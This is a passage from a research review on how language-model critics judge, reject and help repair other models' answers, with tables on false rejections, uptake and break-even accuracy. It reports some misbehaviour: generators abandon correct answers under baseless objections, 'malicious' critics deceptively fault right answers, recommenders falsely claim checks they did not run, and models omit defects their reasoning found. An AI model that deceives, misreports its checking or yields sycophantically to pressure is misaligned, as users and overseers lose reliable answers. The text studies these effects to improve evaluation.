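where z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means that the critic tells right from wrong better. A negative *c* means that it leans towards rejecting.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this to five models that checked restaurant recommendations. The user set several requirements, and the recommended restaurant either met them all or broke exactly one. The critic also saw customer reviews, which always included one that exposed the problem. The only things that varied were the labels on the reviews and how much the recommender appeared to say about its own checking, from nothing to a long account that falsely claimed to have verified the broken requirement. With unlabelled reviews, the results were:

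| Account of the checking | Wrong recommendations rejected (%) | Right recommendations rejected (%) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99 | 50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100 | 60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a specific claim | 100 | 60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

An impressive account led critics to reject more good work rather than accept more bad work. Their sensitivity hardly changed, but their criterion shifted towards rejection. Chen and colleagues estimate that the detailed account would be worth having only if missing an error were about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection. However, the evidence against each bad recommendation was easy to see, so detection was unlikely to fall much, and a persuasive account might still hide a subtler error.

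False rejections by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the longest one, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 22% to 30%. Qwen's stated confidence was about 94 out of 100 both when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and when it correctly accepted one, so a developer could not use its confidence to filter out the mistakes.

In about 60% of the false rejections, the critic complained that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated that complaint and cut Qwen's false rejections under the longest account from 96% to 65%. The rest arose partly because critics treated a requirement as failed when no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

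Applying the same formulas to Tanveer's counts, with the correction for extreme rates that Chen and colleagues use, gives a *d′* of about 1.4 and a *c* of about −0.3 for self-critique, and a *d′* of about 2.1 and a *c* of about +0.9 for the critic from another family. The critic from another family was therefore somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones and much less prone to reject answers, although the estimate depends on a single false rejection.

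Models that nobody has asked to criticize tend to err the other way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, gave models questions with images and watched whether they pointed out defects such as a missing picture or a contradiction. This tests scrutiny of a user's question, which is a different job from judging a generator's answer, but it gives both rates for 639 matched pairs of sound and defective questions:

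| Model | Defective questions flagged (%) | Sound questions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8 | 18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2 | 0.9 |

For the five models whose reasoning Li and colleagues could read, the final replies omitted 46% of the defects identified in the reasoning.

Newer models differ in how well they recognize flawed problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on solvable engineering problems and on flawed versions that had no valid solution. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 solvable problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7. So being good at a task doesn't make a model a good critic of it, at least when nobody tells the model that a problem may be flawed. These scores may also be unstable, since Opus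 5 rejected flawed problems better than Opus 4.8 in one round of testing, but the gap did not reappear in a second.

Programs that models write to check other agents' work are too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote such programs, with GPT-6 Astra ranking first. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. On average, they accepted 79% of valid solutions to tool-calling tasks but only 40% of valid solutions to coding tasks. This is probably because correct code can take many forms and the checking programs accept only some of them. If so, false rejections should be more common on tasks with more possible correct answers.

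### Finding, locating and fixing

In Tanveer's trial, self-critique caught 41 wrong answers, and the generator repaired only nine of them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, splits the work into three abilities: *detection* (recognizing that a solution is wrong), *localization* (identifying the first faulty step) and *correction* (producing the right answer). Li tested older models on 500 of the harder school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using only the solutions that each model had got wrong:

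| Model | First-attempt accuracy | Errors detected | Fixed when asked to recheck | Fixed with a hint about location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 26 of 168 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 19 of 148 |

Haiku fixed nearly three times as many errors as it detected. This is possible because a model asked to recheck its answer may solve the problem again, and can get it right without identifying the original mistake. GPT-3.5 recognized most of its errors but fixed only about a quarter. A model's ability to detect errors can therefore differ from its ability to correct them. The detection figures are hard to interpret, however, because Li did not ask the models to judge their right answers. GPT-3.5 may have been eight times better than Haiku at spotting errors, or just far more likely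 to call any solution incorrect.

The models generated the location hints themselves, and Li does not report how often the hints pointed to the right step. The hints reduced the number of repairs for GPT-3.5 and Haiku, probably because many pointed to the wrong step. DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight, although according to the abstract hints hurt all three models. Earlier work by Gladys Tyen and colleagues, which Tanveer cites, found that models struggle to find logical mistakes but correct them reliably when given the true location. Together these results suggest that locating the error is the weak step, and that a critic that misplaces an error may be worse than one that only flags that an error exists.

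Li also argues that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. Li's evidence is that DeepSeek fixed 17% of its errors, while the weaker models fixed 27% and 29%. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, and the data do not establish Li's claim.

### What counts as a right answer

These rates all depend on knowing which answers are right. Mathematics tests usually check only the final number, so when a critic correctly rejects bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, this is recorded as a false rejection. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026), GPT-5.4 examined solutions that a small model had written to hard geometry problems. It rejected all 195 solutions with a wrong answer, but also 181 of the 195 with a correct answer. Scoring by the final answer would count those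 181 as false rejections, even if their reasoning was bad.

GPT-5.4 may well have been right to reject these solutions, even though their final answers were correct. Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts on correct-answer solutions and agreed with all of them, and a second model agreed with 33 of 34. But 12 of those 20 verdicts were acceptances, so the human reviewers confirmed only eight of the 181 rejections. Yue and Qu also note that about 12% of the rejections depended on facts about the figure that the written description did not fully settle. Some of the 18 right answers that self-critique rejected in Tanveer's trial may also have rested on faulty reasoning. Changing them still lowered the score, which counts only the final number.

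A right answer is harder to define for free text. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on scientific papers, including copies of 15 machine learning papers with no inserted errors. GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to these 15, nearly nine per paper, and a panel judged only 12 clearly false. A structured prompt reduced the objections to 69 and the clearly false ones to nine, but raised the false share from 9% to 13%. A false rejection rate for whole papers would be close to 100% here and not useful, because almost any paper contains something a reader could fairly criticize.

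## How generators respond to criticism

The effect of a critique depends on how the generator responds to it. In Tanveer's trial, the generator limited the damage by ignoring most of the false rejections. But generators can also fail by keeping wrong answers after sound objections or by giving up right answers after bad ones. The same model can do either, depending on how the criticism is delivered.

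### Sound criticism that changes nothing

*Precise but Uncoupled* measured uptake in the two designs described earlier, the planner-executor-reviewer pipeline and the open discussion, using gpt-oss-120b on all 4,181 competition problems. It counted any critique that rejected a wrong answer as useful, whether or not the critique's reasons were sound.

| | Pipeline with reviewer | Open discussion |
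|---|---|---|
| Rejections that hit a wrong answer (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Answer changed after a useful critique (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Wrong answers repaired after rejection | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers that survived a false rejection | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Problems solved on the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Problems solved within three submissions | 85.2% | 89.2% |

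The pipeline's reviewer was more accurate in choosing which answers to reject, but two thirds of its useful critiques did not change the answer. Across all problems where the first candidate was wrong, the pipeline kept the same wrong answer in 48.8%, while the discussion did so in 26.2%. The discussion more often replaced a wrong answer with a different wrong one (48.1%, against 40.2% in the pipeline).

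In one recorded case, a valid objection did not change the final answer. The problem asks for the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence bounded, which is 1 + 1/2²⁰²⁰. The executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that some values slightly above 1 also work, and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹). That value is a tiny amount too small, so adopting it would have replaced one wrong answer with another. The objection also came at the end of the second and last review round, so the executor apparently never had a turn to use it. A version of the pipeline with more review rounds solved 86.3% of the problems, which suggests that the round limit explains only part of the gap.

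The study then changed how the executor received criticism and reran the pipeline on every problem. In one version, the executor had to begin its reply by acknowledging the reviewer's points. In the other, the program put the critique beside the current answer in the text the executor was working from, instead of in a separate advice field.

| Version | Problems solved | Wrong first answers left unchanged | Uptake of useful critique |
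|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 85.2% | 48.8% | 33.6% |
| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 79.2% | 17.5–20.0% |
| Critique in the working text | 86.3% | 69.8% | 22.7–24.7% |
| Open discussion | 89.2% | 26.2% | 93.5% |

The ranges reflect the two values the study gives for each altered version. Forced acknowledgement made things worse, probably because the executor could write the required sentence and then repeat its old answer. Putting the critique in the working text raised accuracy slightly. Uptake was higher than with forced acknowledgement, but not higher than in the original pipeline. The study's explanation is that the change may have helped the executor solve some problems before they drew a useful critique, which would change the set of problems counted.

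*Precise but Uncoupled* describes this evidence as directional rather than causal. The pipeline and the discussion differ in prompts, memory, who sees the current answer and who must approve it. The discussion's rules also raise uptake by themselves, since a candidate that one agent rejects cannot proceed without a new round of approval. And the altered pipelines cannot show whether the executor overlooked the critique or read it and gave it less weight than its own reasoning.

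Low uptake also protected the pipeline from its reviewer's mistakes, as the survival rates in the first table show. With more review rounds, the share of the pipeline's falsely rejected answers that ended up wrong rose from about 8% to 18%. Net of the damage it caused, review raised accuracy by 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 points in the discussion. That difference is only about one point, while the discussion was 5.8 points ahead on first submissions. Much of its lead therefore probably came from better candidates before any voting, although the review figures also include later submissions.

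On 835 of the problems, with agents running Gemma 3, uptake was 9.2% in the pipeline and 74.2% in the discussion. But the pipeline solved more problems, 65.6% against 58.7%, so high uptake does not guarantee a better result.

### Giving up a right answer

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite failure, using critics that object regardless of merit. A "hypercritical" critic faults every answer, while a "malicious" one uses the answer key to fault only right answers. Some critics used a stock phrase of doubt, some invented studies and statistics, and some cited real web pages. The generator had instructions to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted, so the losses below occurred despite a warning.

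The table gives accuracy before and after one objection from a hypercritical critic that cites invented evidence. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. In WinoGrande, the model must choose between two words in each sentence.

| Generator | ARC-Challenge (%) | GPQA (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5 → 54.6 | 44.1 → 33.9 | 87.1 → 39.8 |
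| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.3 → 68.0 | 38.3 → 29.0 | 72.4 → 48.0 |
| o3-mini | 97.2 → 92.9 | 70.0 → 64.7 | 88.5 → 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 97.6 → 95.4 | 68.7 → 67.7 | 91.3 → 88.3 |

On WinoGrande, GPT-4o and Qwen ended up below the 50% accuracy that guessing would give. The reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, held up much better. GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 96.5% to 76.0% even in response to the stock phrase, which offered no argument.

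A small net loss can hide many changed answers. On GPQA, o4-mini lost only one point under the hypercritical critic because it repaired about a third of its wrong answers, which nearly offset the correct answers it lost. It lost 10.6 points under the malicious critic, which gave it no chance to repair wrong answers. The quality of the critic also mattered. Qwen's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 68.0% when the critic was another copy of Qwen and to 60.4% when it was GPT-4.1.

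Objections backed by real web pages did the most harm. Ming and colleagues built a set of 1,282 questions for which a web-searching model had found plausible support for a different answer on three separate attempts. After one such objection, accuracy fell by more than 50% for most of the stronger models, with o4-mini the exception. But some of these objections are fair. One question was which of four products can be made using petroleum as a raw material, and the expected answer was plastic soda bottles. The critic argued for aluminium cans, because smelters use a form of coke that refineries make from crude oil. A model that switches here is responding to a fact and a loosely worded question. The best response might be to say that both answers are defensible, but the models did so in at most 27% of cases, even when explicitly allowed to.

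Repeated objections made some generators switch back and forth between right and wrong answers. Over four rounds with a hypercritical critic, one of the most common patterns for GPT-4o and Qwen was right, wrong, right, wrong, right. For these questions, whether the final answer was correct depended on how many rounds the developer had chosen. None of o4-mini's five most common patterns alternated in this way.

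Newer models can still abandon right answers when challenged without a reason. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on questions about cause and effect in which correlation suggests the wrong answer. Asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned 20% of its right answers and fixed 24.5% of its 50 wrong ones. Since it had answered 96.3% of the questions correctly, challenging every answer would spoil far more answers than it fixed. The 20% figure is uncertain, because the same challenge overturned only 4 of 49 right answers (8.2%) in a separate run.

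Chang and Geng also varied what the critique contained and found that the harm came from stating that the answer was incorrect. Critiques that included this statement overturned between 10% and 31% of right answers, while critiques that examined only the causal reasoning, without calling the answer wrong, overturned none in about 300 tests on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2.

Models also repaired fewer wrong answers when the critique left out the verdict. GPT-4 Turbo repaired 90.5% of its wrong answers when the critique included the verdict and drew on the benchmark's own explanation of the error, but 55.9% when the critic worked from the model's reasoning alone. It repaired only 34.5% when the critique left out the causal concepts, whereas in a similar comparison GPT-5.2 did about as well with any structured critique. All of these questions test for one specific kind of mistake, so a critic that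 looks for that mistake has an advantage it would lack on a mixed set of tasks.

### A new tone and the same answer

Generators can also respond to criticism by changing how they talk without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured these two kinds of change separately. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Each question had a fixed list of options and no correct answer. Some committees used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and others combined them with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

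The models first answered independently and then replied to one another. At each turn, the replying model was instructed to seek common ground or to stress-test the other's position, or was given no instruction about tone. With each reply, it reported how strongly it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now chose.

Models reported strong agreement with each other's arguments in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. A judge model that could not see the instructions or the reported labels mostly found the same level of agreement in the text, so the instructions affected what the models wrote as well as the labels they chose. However, the models rarely changed their answers. The option a model gave in its last turn of a debate matched its initial one in 92.2–96.6% of cases, depending on the committee.

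In the mixed committees, Qian then privately told one model to argue against the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The share of replies to its objections that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the recipients changed their option only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

Part of the reason may be that models stick to an answer once they have written it down. Before stating an answer, Qwen gave the option it later chose a probability of 45.9%. At its next turn, with its own answer in the text, the probability was 93.0%. Qian attributes the jump to stating an answer rather than to the debate. Later objections barely moved that figure, but after a forced objection Qwen's agreement with its own earlier reasoning fell from 6.76 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Inkling's agreement with its own earlier reasoning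 barely changed.

Models often changed their answer when they strongly agreed with a peer's objection. All of them did in the committees of GPT-5.6 models, and 55% did in the mixed committees. Each figure is based on 20 turns or fewer, and the link is partly to be expected, because a model that has just changed its answer is likely to report agreement. In one such case, the peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first model had not considered. Qian suggests giving the members different information or tools instead of different tones, but did not test this.

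The study did not measure whether debate improved the answers. On a question of opinion, a model that keeps its answer when given no new facts has not made an error, so these results are not evidence of the stubbornness seen in the mathematics pipeline. The study also used newer models than Ming and colleagues did, its questions had no right answer, and the objections came from a peer with its own view rather than from a judge. Any of these differences could explain why its models kept their answers while those tested by Ming and colleagues readily changed theirs.

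### Changing a wrong answer to another wrong one

A generator that acts on a sound objection can also get the correction wrong. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) ran peer debate and self-critique with five models on mathematics and science questions, and used a program to compare each answer with the previous one. "Detection" in the title means only that the answer changed, which can also happen when a model recomputes or reformats it. Across 14 combinations of model, test and procedure, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The table shows four of these combinations. AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

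| Model and test | Procedure | Changed answers | New answer wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K | debate | 426 | 93.7% | 42.0% → 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 on AIME | debate | 431 | 84.2% | 36.7% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 on GPQA | self-critique | 126 | 65.9% | 66.5% → 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPQA | debate | 116 | 53.4% | 68.6% → 74.1% |

On AIME, Nilayam and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 8.5 points although 84.2% of the answers the generator changed ended up wrong. This contradicts their conclusion that extra agents or rounds cannot raise accuracy as long as most changes end in a wrong answer. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy, so a few corrections are enough to raise it if the generator rarely changes right answers.

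They report that under 2% of changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but their accuracy figures do not fit that number. When GPT-4.1 criticized its own GPQA answers, about 43 of the 126 changes produced a right answer. If almost none of the other 83 had replaced a right answer, accuracy would have risen by about seven points, but it fell by two. Unless unreadable answers account for much of the loss, roughly 55 of those 83 changes must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 53–94% range therefore mixes this damage with miscorrections, so it does not measure how often a generator fails to fix an error that a critic has correctly identified.

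The study gives firmer evidence that models differ in how often they change their answers. On the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer in 9.2% of debate turns and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.3%, although they began with similar accuracy (76% and 79%). On GPQA the rates were 8.4% and 1.7%. Only Gemini gained accuracy, and it did so on both tests, so changing its answers less often was not a handicap. However, Gemini ran with its reasoning mode off, and it might behave differently with it on.

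Other experiments separate the ability to identify wrong answers from the ability to correct them. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models reconsidered their answers to MalAlgoQA, a set of questions with objective answers. They were between 3 and 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, so they could identify their errors to some extent. But among the four models with legible before-and-after scores, self-critique lowered accuracy by one or two points, and guidance from an oracle, a source with the correct answers, raised it by only about three to six. On a subjective rating task built from IMDb film reviews, the models revised wrong answers hardly more often than right ones, so they could not reliably identify their errors there.

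Asking a generator to recheck its answer more than once can help when the answer is known to be wrong. Li reports that Claude 3 Haiku fixed 60.8% of its wrong mathematics answers over several rounds, about twice as many as with a single recheck. The test included only wrong answers, so it did not measure whether extra rounds would make right answers wrong.

A model may fail to correct an error even when told exactly where it is. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a small classifier used a model's internal activity to flag steps where the arithmetic was probably wrong. It flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. When asked to redo just the flagged step, the model corrected only 11.8% of the errors (about 21), even with the best wording of the request. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models reliably correct mistakes once they know the true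 location. One possible explanation is that the request named the step but gave no reason to calculate it differently, so the model mostly repeated its error. The model also left nearly all of the wrongly flagged steps unchanged, unlike GPT-5.2 when asked "Are you sure?"

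## When repairs outnumber damage: the arithmetic

On a task with right answers, critique raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it damages. Seven quantities decide the balance:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | baseline accuracy |
| *s* | detection rate |
| *f* | false rejection rate |
| *a*₁ | uptake after a sound rejection |
| *a*₂ | uptake after a false rejection |
| *r* | chance that a changed wrong answer becomes right |
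| *d* | chance that a changed right answer becomes wrong |

For a repair, the first answer has to be wrong, the critic has to reject it, the generator has to change it, and the new answer has to be right. Damage follows the same path from a right answer to a wrong one. Multiplying the chances along each path gives

net change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)·*s*·*a*₁·*r* − *p*·*f*·*a*₂·*d*

Suppose a critic rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the generator changes every answer the critic rejects. On 1,000 yes/no questions with a baseline of 80%, the critic rejects 140 of the 200 wrong answers, which all become right, and 80 of the 800 right answers, which all become wrong. Accuracy rises to 86%. Now suppose the questions ask for a number, and the generator finds the correct one only a fifth of the time when it replaces a wrong answer. It then repairs 28 answers and still damages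 80, so accuracy drops to 74.8%.

Setting the net change to zero gives the break-even baseline:

*p** = *s*·*a*₁·*r* / (*s*·*a*₁·*r* + *f*·*a*₂·*d*)

Critique raises a generator's accuracy when its baseline is below *p** and lowers it when the baseline is above. For the critic in the example, *p** is 87.5% on the yes/no questions and about 58% on the numerical ones. The same critic can therefore help a weak generator and harm a strong one. In Zhang's test on BoolQ, *p** was 86.5% and the model started at 89.3%, so critique lowered its accuracy.

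When a critic rejects a generator's answers, the generator can be much more likely to change the wrong ones than the right ones. After self-critique in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, the generator changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that the critic rejected but only 3 of the 18 right ones. If it had also changed the other 15 right answers, its accuracy would have been 43%, nine points below its baseline.

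People are selective in a similar way. *Apples to Oranges* (Kim, 2018) analysed two datasets from multiple-choice exams. The changes examinees made raised their scores on average, but changing the answers they kept would have lowered their scores.

### How often a rejection has to be right

The same balance sets a minimum standard for the critic. Let π be the critic's *precision*, the share of its rejections that hit a wrong answer. Critique then pays only if

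π > *a*₂·*d* / (*a*₁·*r* + *a*₂·*d*)

If the generator is as likely to change its answer after a mistaken rejection as after a correct one, repairs outnumber damage on a two-label task only when more than half of the rejections are correct. On a task with more possible answers, if the generator repairs only a fifth of the wrong answers it changes, and changing a right answer always spoils it, more than five in six rejections have to be correct.

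Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derived this rule for a system that flags doubtful solutions and has the model try those problems again. The model, Llama-2-7B, is old and small, and it solved 27.8% of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems at the first attempt. A trained classifier flagged 540 solutions, of which 473 were wrong and 67 right. The retries repaired 58 of the wrong solutions and damaged 50 of the right ones. At those rates, the classifier needed 85.9% precision to break even, and it had 87.6%. The net gain was eight problems, which could easily be chance (p = 0.50).

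Hegde estimates that a perfect classifier with the same number of flags would have gained about 66 problems. Doubling the repair rate would have gained as many, and raising it to 50% would have gained 187. The classifier estimate assumes that the repair and damage rates stay the same, but a better classifier would flag different kinds of error, which might be easier or harder to repair. Two thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation, usually because the model had chosen a wrong method or misread the question and then calculated correctly. A retry then has no false equation to correct and amounts to a fresh attempt at a problem the model has just failed.

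Hegde concludes that repair is the bottleneck, whereas Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, conclude that detection is. Their checker looked up claims such as molecular formulas in a database and gave the model the correct value whenever a claim failed. The checker flagged between 19% and 94% of errors, depending on the kind of claim, and models repaired 80–97% of the errors it flagged. For molecular formulas, the model's error rate was 22% before checking. The checker detected 82% of these errors and the model repaired 97% of those detected, which predicts an error rate of 4.5% after checking if false rejections are ignored. Polat and colleagues observed 4%.

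The two conclusions are compatible because the share of errors fixed is the share detected times the share of those repaired, so the lower rate limits the gain. Polat and colleagues also tried a detector that flagged claims when the model's repeated answers disagreed, but did not supply the correct value. It raised the detection rate for errors in formation energies, a property of chemical compounds, from 19% to at least 94%, but accuracy did not improve. Fewer than half of the flagged claims became correct after a retry, and with one model the detector also flagged 94% of the correct answers.

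### What the answer space changes

How the answer space enters the formula is an inference from the definitions above rather than a published result. It affects the chance of repair first. Changing a wrong yes/no label always repairs it, but with more than two options, as Kim points out for exam questions, the change may land on another wrong answer. If a task has *k* options and the generator switches blindly, the chance of repair is 1/(*k* − 1). For a critic that rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and a generator that always complies:

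| Options | Chance of repair | Break-even baseline | Precision the critic needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 77.8% | 67% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 70.0% | 75% |
| 6 | 1/5 | 58.3% | 83% |
| 10 | 1/9 | 43.8% | 90% |

Real generators don't pick a new answer at random. Some knowledge of the subject makes repair more likely, and a tempting wrong option makes it less likely. When the answer can be any number, a random change would almost never be right, so repair depends on whether the generator can solve a problem it has just got wrong. In the tests by Nilayam and colleagues, most changed answers were wrong. Repair can still be likely when there are many possible answers, if the objection contains the right one. That was the case in the chemistry study, where the models repaired 97% of the flagged molecular formulas.

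The answer space also affects the chance of damage. If a task has one right answer, changing that answer always does damage, whether there are two options or a million. Free text has many acceptable versions, so a rewrite of a good paragraph may also be good, and *d* can be small. A constrained answer space therefore raises the chance of both repair and damage. Exact-answer problems have the worst combination, a low chance of repair and a high chance of damage, because only one of many possible answers is right. If a rewrite of free text had a 20% chance of repair and a 20% chance of damage, the break-even baseline would be 87.5%, as it is for two labels, but gains and losses would be only a fifth as large.

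Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, measured repair and damage rates in answers to questions about company finances. They divided each answer into *requirements*, the facts that a complete answer must state correctly. When a model checked its draft against the source and revised it, it recovered 8.1% of the requirements it had missed and lost 6.7% of those it had met. At these average rates, revision helps only drafts that meet less than about 55% of their requirements. Editing only the claims that conflict with the source recovered 13.8% and lost 2.4%, which raises that threshold to about 85%. One of the three sets of questions asks only for a number, so this isn't a pure test of free text.

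Needless rewriting can still do harm on tasks with many acceptable answers. Stav and colleagues had models play Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to several target words. After self-critique, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models' scores rose.

The results that Stav and colleagues report for the same model on tasks with right answers show how much the baseline matters. The repair, damage and break-even figures below follow from their counts:

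| Task (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Baseline | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Break-even baseline | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT logic problems | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | +18.0 |
| Reasoning, open answer | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 37% | +3.2 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | −0.5 |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 14% | +2.5 |

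On the expert questions, the model changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones but still became more accurate overall, because it had few right answers to begin with. On the reasoning questions, multiple choice had both more repair and more damage than open answers, as the inference predicts. Across all five models, though, the repair rate was nearly the same in both formats (17% for open answers and 19% for multiple choice), while the damage rate was 16% for open answers and 22% for multiple choice. The two formats used different questions, and each rate combines detection, uptake and what happens after a change, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the answer space.

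Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, removed the first of these problems by asking the same questions in both formats. Their six models revised answers to questions about ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions for up to five rounds. The models seldom went from right to wrong or from wrong to right when they chose from a list. They did both more often when they wrote their own answers, with mostly helpful changes in early rounds and more harmful ones later. A short list of options may therefore lower uptake, which would offset its higher chance of repair. Models graded the open answers, so some of the extra changes may be grading errors.

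### Repeated rounds

The break-even baseline is also where accuracy ends up if critique continues indefinitely. Let *R* = *s*·*a*₁·*r* be the share of wrong answers that a round repairs, and *D* = *f*·*a*₂·*d* the share of right answers that it damages. If both rates stay constant, accuracy after *i* rounds is

*p** + (1 − *R* − *D*)^*i* · (*p* − *p**)

*MarkovScale* (2026) derives an equivalent formula, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit for a single question. With the rates from Zhang's BoolQ test, accuracy would fall from 89.3% to 88.2% after one round and 87.5% after two, before approaching 86.5%. A generator that starts below its break-even baseline gains from every round, but by less each time. If *R* and *D* sum to more than 1, accuracy alternates between above and below the limit, much as GPT-4o's answers switched between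 right and wrong under a critic that always objected.

Constant rates are a strong assumption. The errors that remain after a round are probably the hardest to repair, so *R* should fall with each round. Rahmani and colleagues found that accuracy mostly stopped rising after the first one or two rounds, which fits either constant or falling rates.

### The debate benefit condition

Parmar and colleagues derived a simpler form of the balance to explain why their critic helped with some data-cleaning tasks and harmed others. They call it the *debate benefit condition*. Debate helps when

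*p*_c / (1 − *p*_c) × *p*_r > *p*_g / (1 − *p*_g)

Here *p*_g is the generator's baseline accuracy, *p*_c is the share of answers that the critic judges correctly, and *p*_r is the chance that the generator repairs an error the critic has caught. Debate helps when the critic's odds of judging correctly, multiplied by the chance of repair, exceed the generator's odds of being right. Suppose the baseline is 80% (odds of 4) and the critic is right 90% of the time (odds of 9). If repair is certain, the product is 9 and debate helps. If the chance of repair is 0.2, the product is 1.8 and debate lowers accuracy.

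The general formula reduces to this condition if *s* = *p*_c, *f* = 1 − *p*_c, the two uptake rates are equal, and *d* = 1. Parmar and colleagues then base the chance of repair on the answer space, putting it at about 1 for detecting errors, 0.5 for correcting them and 0.2 for open-ended generation. They report that the condition predicts the direction of debate's effect on all nine of their task types and produces no false positives in 19 published comparisons.

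A single accuracy figure for the critic doesn't distinguish missed errors from rejected right answers. Tanveer's self-critic judged 75 of 100 answers correctly, which gives odds of 3, and the generator repaired 9 of the 41 errors the critic caught. The product is 0.66, below the generator's odds of 1.08, so the condition predicts a loss. Accuracy instead rose by six points, though that gain could be chance. The prediction was wrong because the condition assumes that the generator acts on sound and false rejections at the same rate, but it ignored most of the false ones.

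### The nine task types

On most of their tasks, Parmar and colleagues rated the critic's accuracy "high" or "low" instead of measuring it. The rating depended on whether the critic could check an answer against the data. The table adds the accuracy that the critic would have needed, given their figures for the baseline and the chance of repair. It has ten rows because it includes the nine tasks they count and one they leave out, on which debate had no effect.

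| Task | Baseline | Chance of repair | Critic's rating | Accuracy needed | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find faulty cells (planted errors) | 0.19 | 1.0 | high | 0.19 | better |
| Propose new values for faulty cells | 0.21 | 0.5 | high | 0.35 | better |
| Locate a single error | 0.67 | 1.0 | high | 0.67 | none |
| Find faulty cells (question set) | 0.82 | 1.0 | high | 0.82 | slightly better |
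| Match records of the same entity | 0.98 | 1.0 | high | 0.98 | slightly better |
| Profile a table, several outputs | 0.54 | 0.2 | low | 0.85 | slightly worse |
| Fill in a missing value | 0.76 | 0.2 | low | 0.94 | worse |
| Plan a cleaning workflow | 0.87 | 0.2 | low | 0.97 | slightly worse |
| Profile a table, one output | 0.92 | 0.2 | low | 0.98 | worse |
| Match columns between tables | 0.97 | 0.4 | low | 0.99 | slightly worse |

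The condition is right about matching records only if "high" means more than 98%. Parmar and colleagues also give a "high" rating to the critic's accuracy on the first task, which they estimate at 68.5%. In the lower half of the table, even a critic that was right 85% of the time would have failed the condition, so the prediction of harm comes mainly from the assumed chance of repair and the baseline. Five of the nine effects were also statistically indistinguishable from zero, so predicting their direction correctly is weak evidence for the condition.

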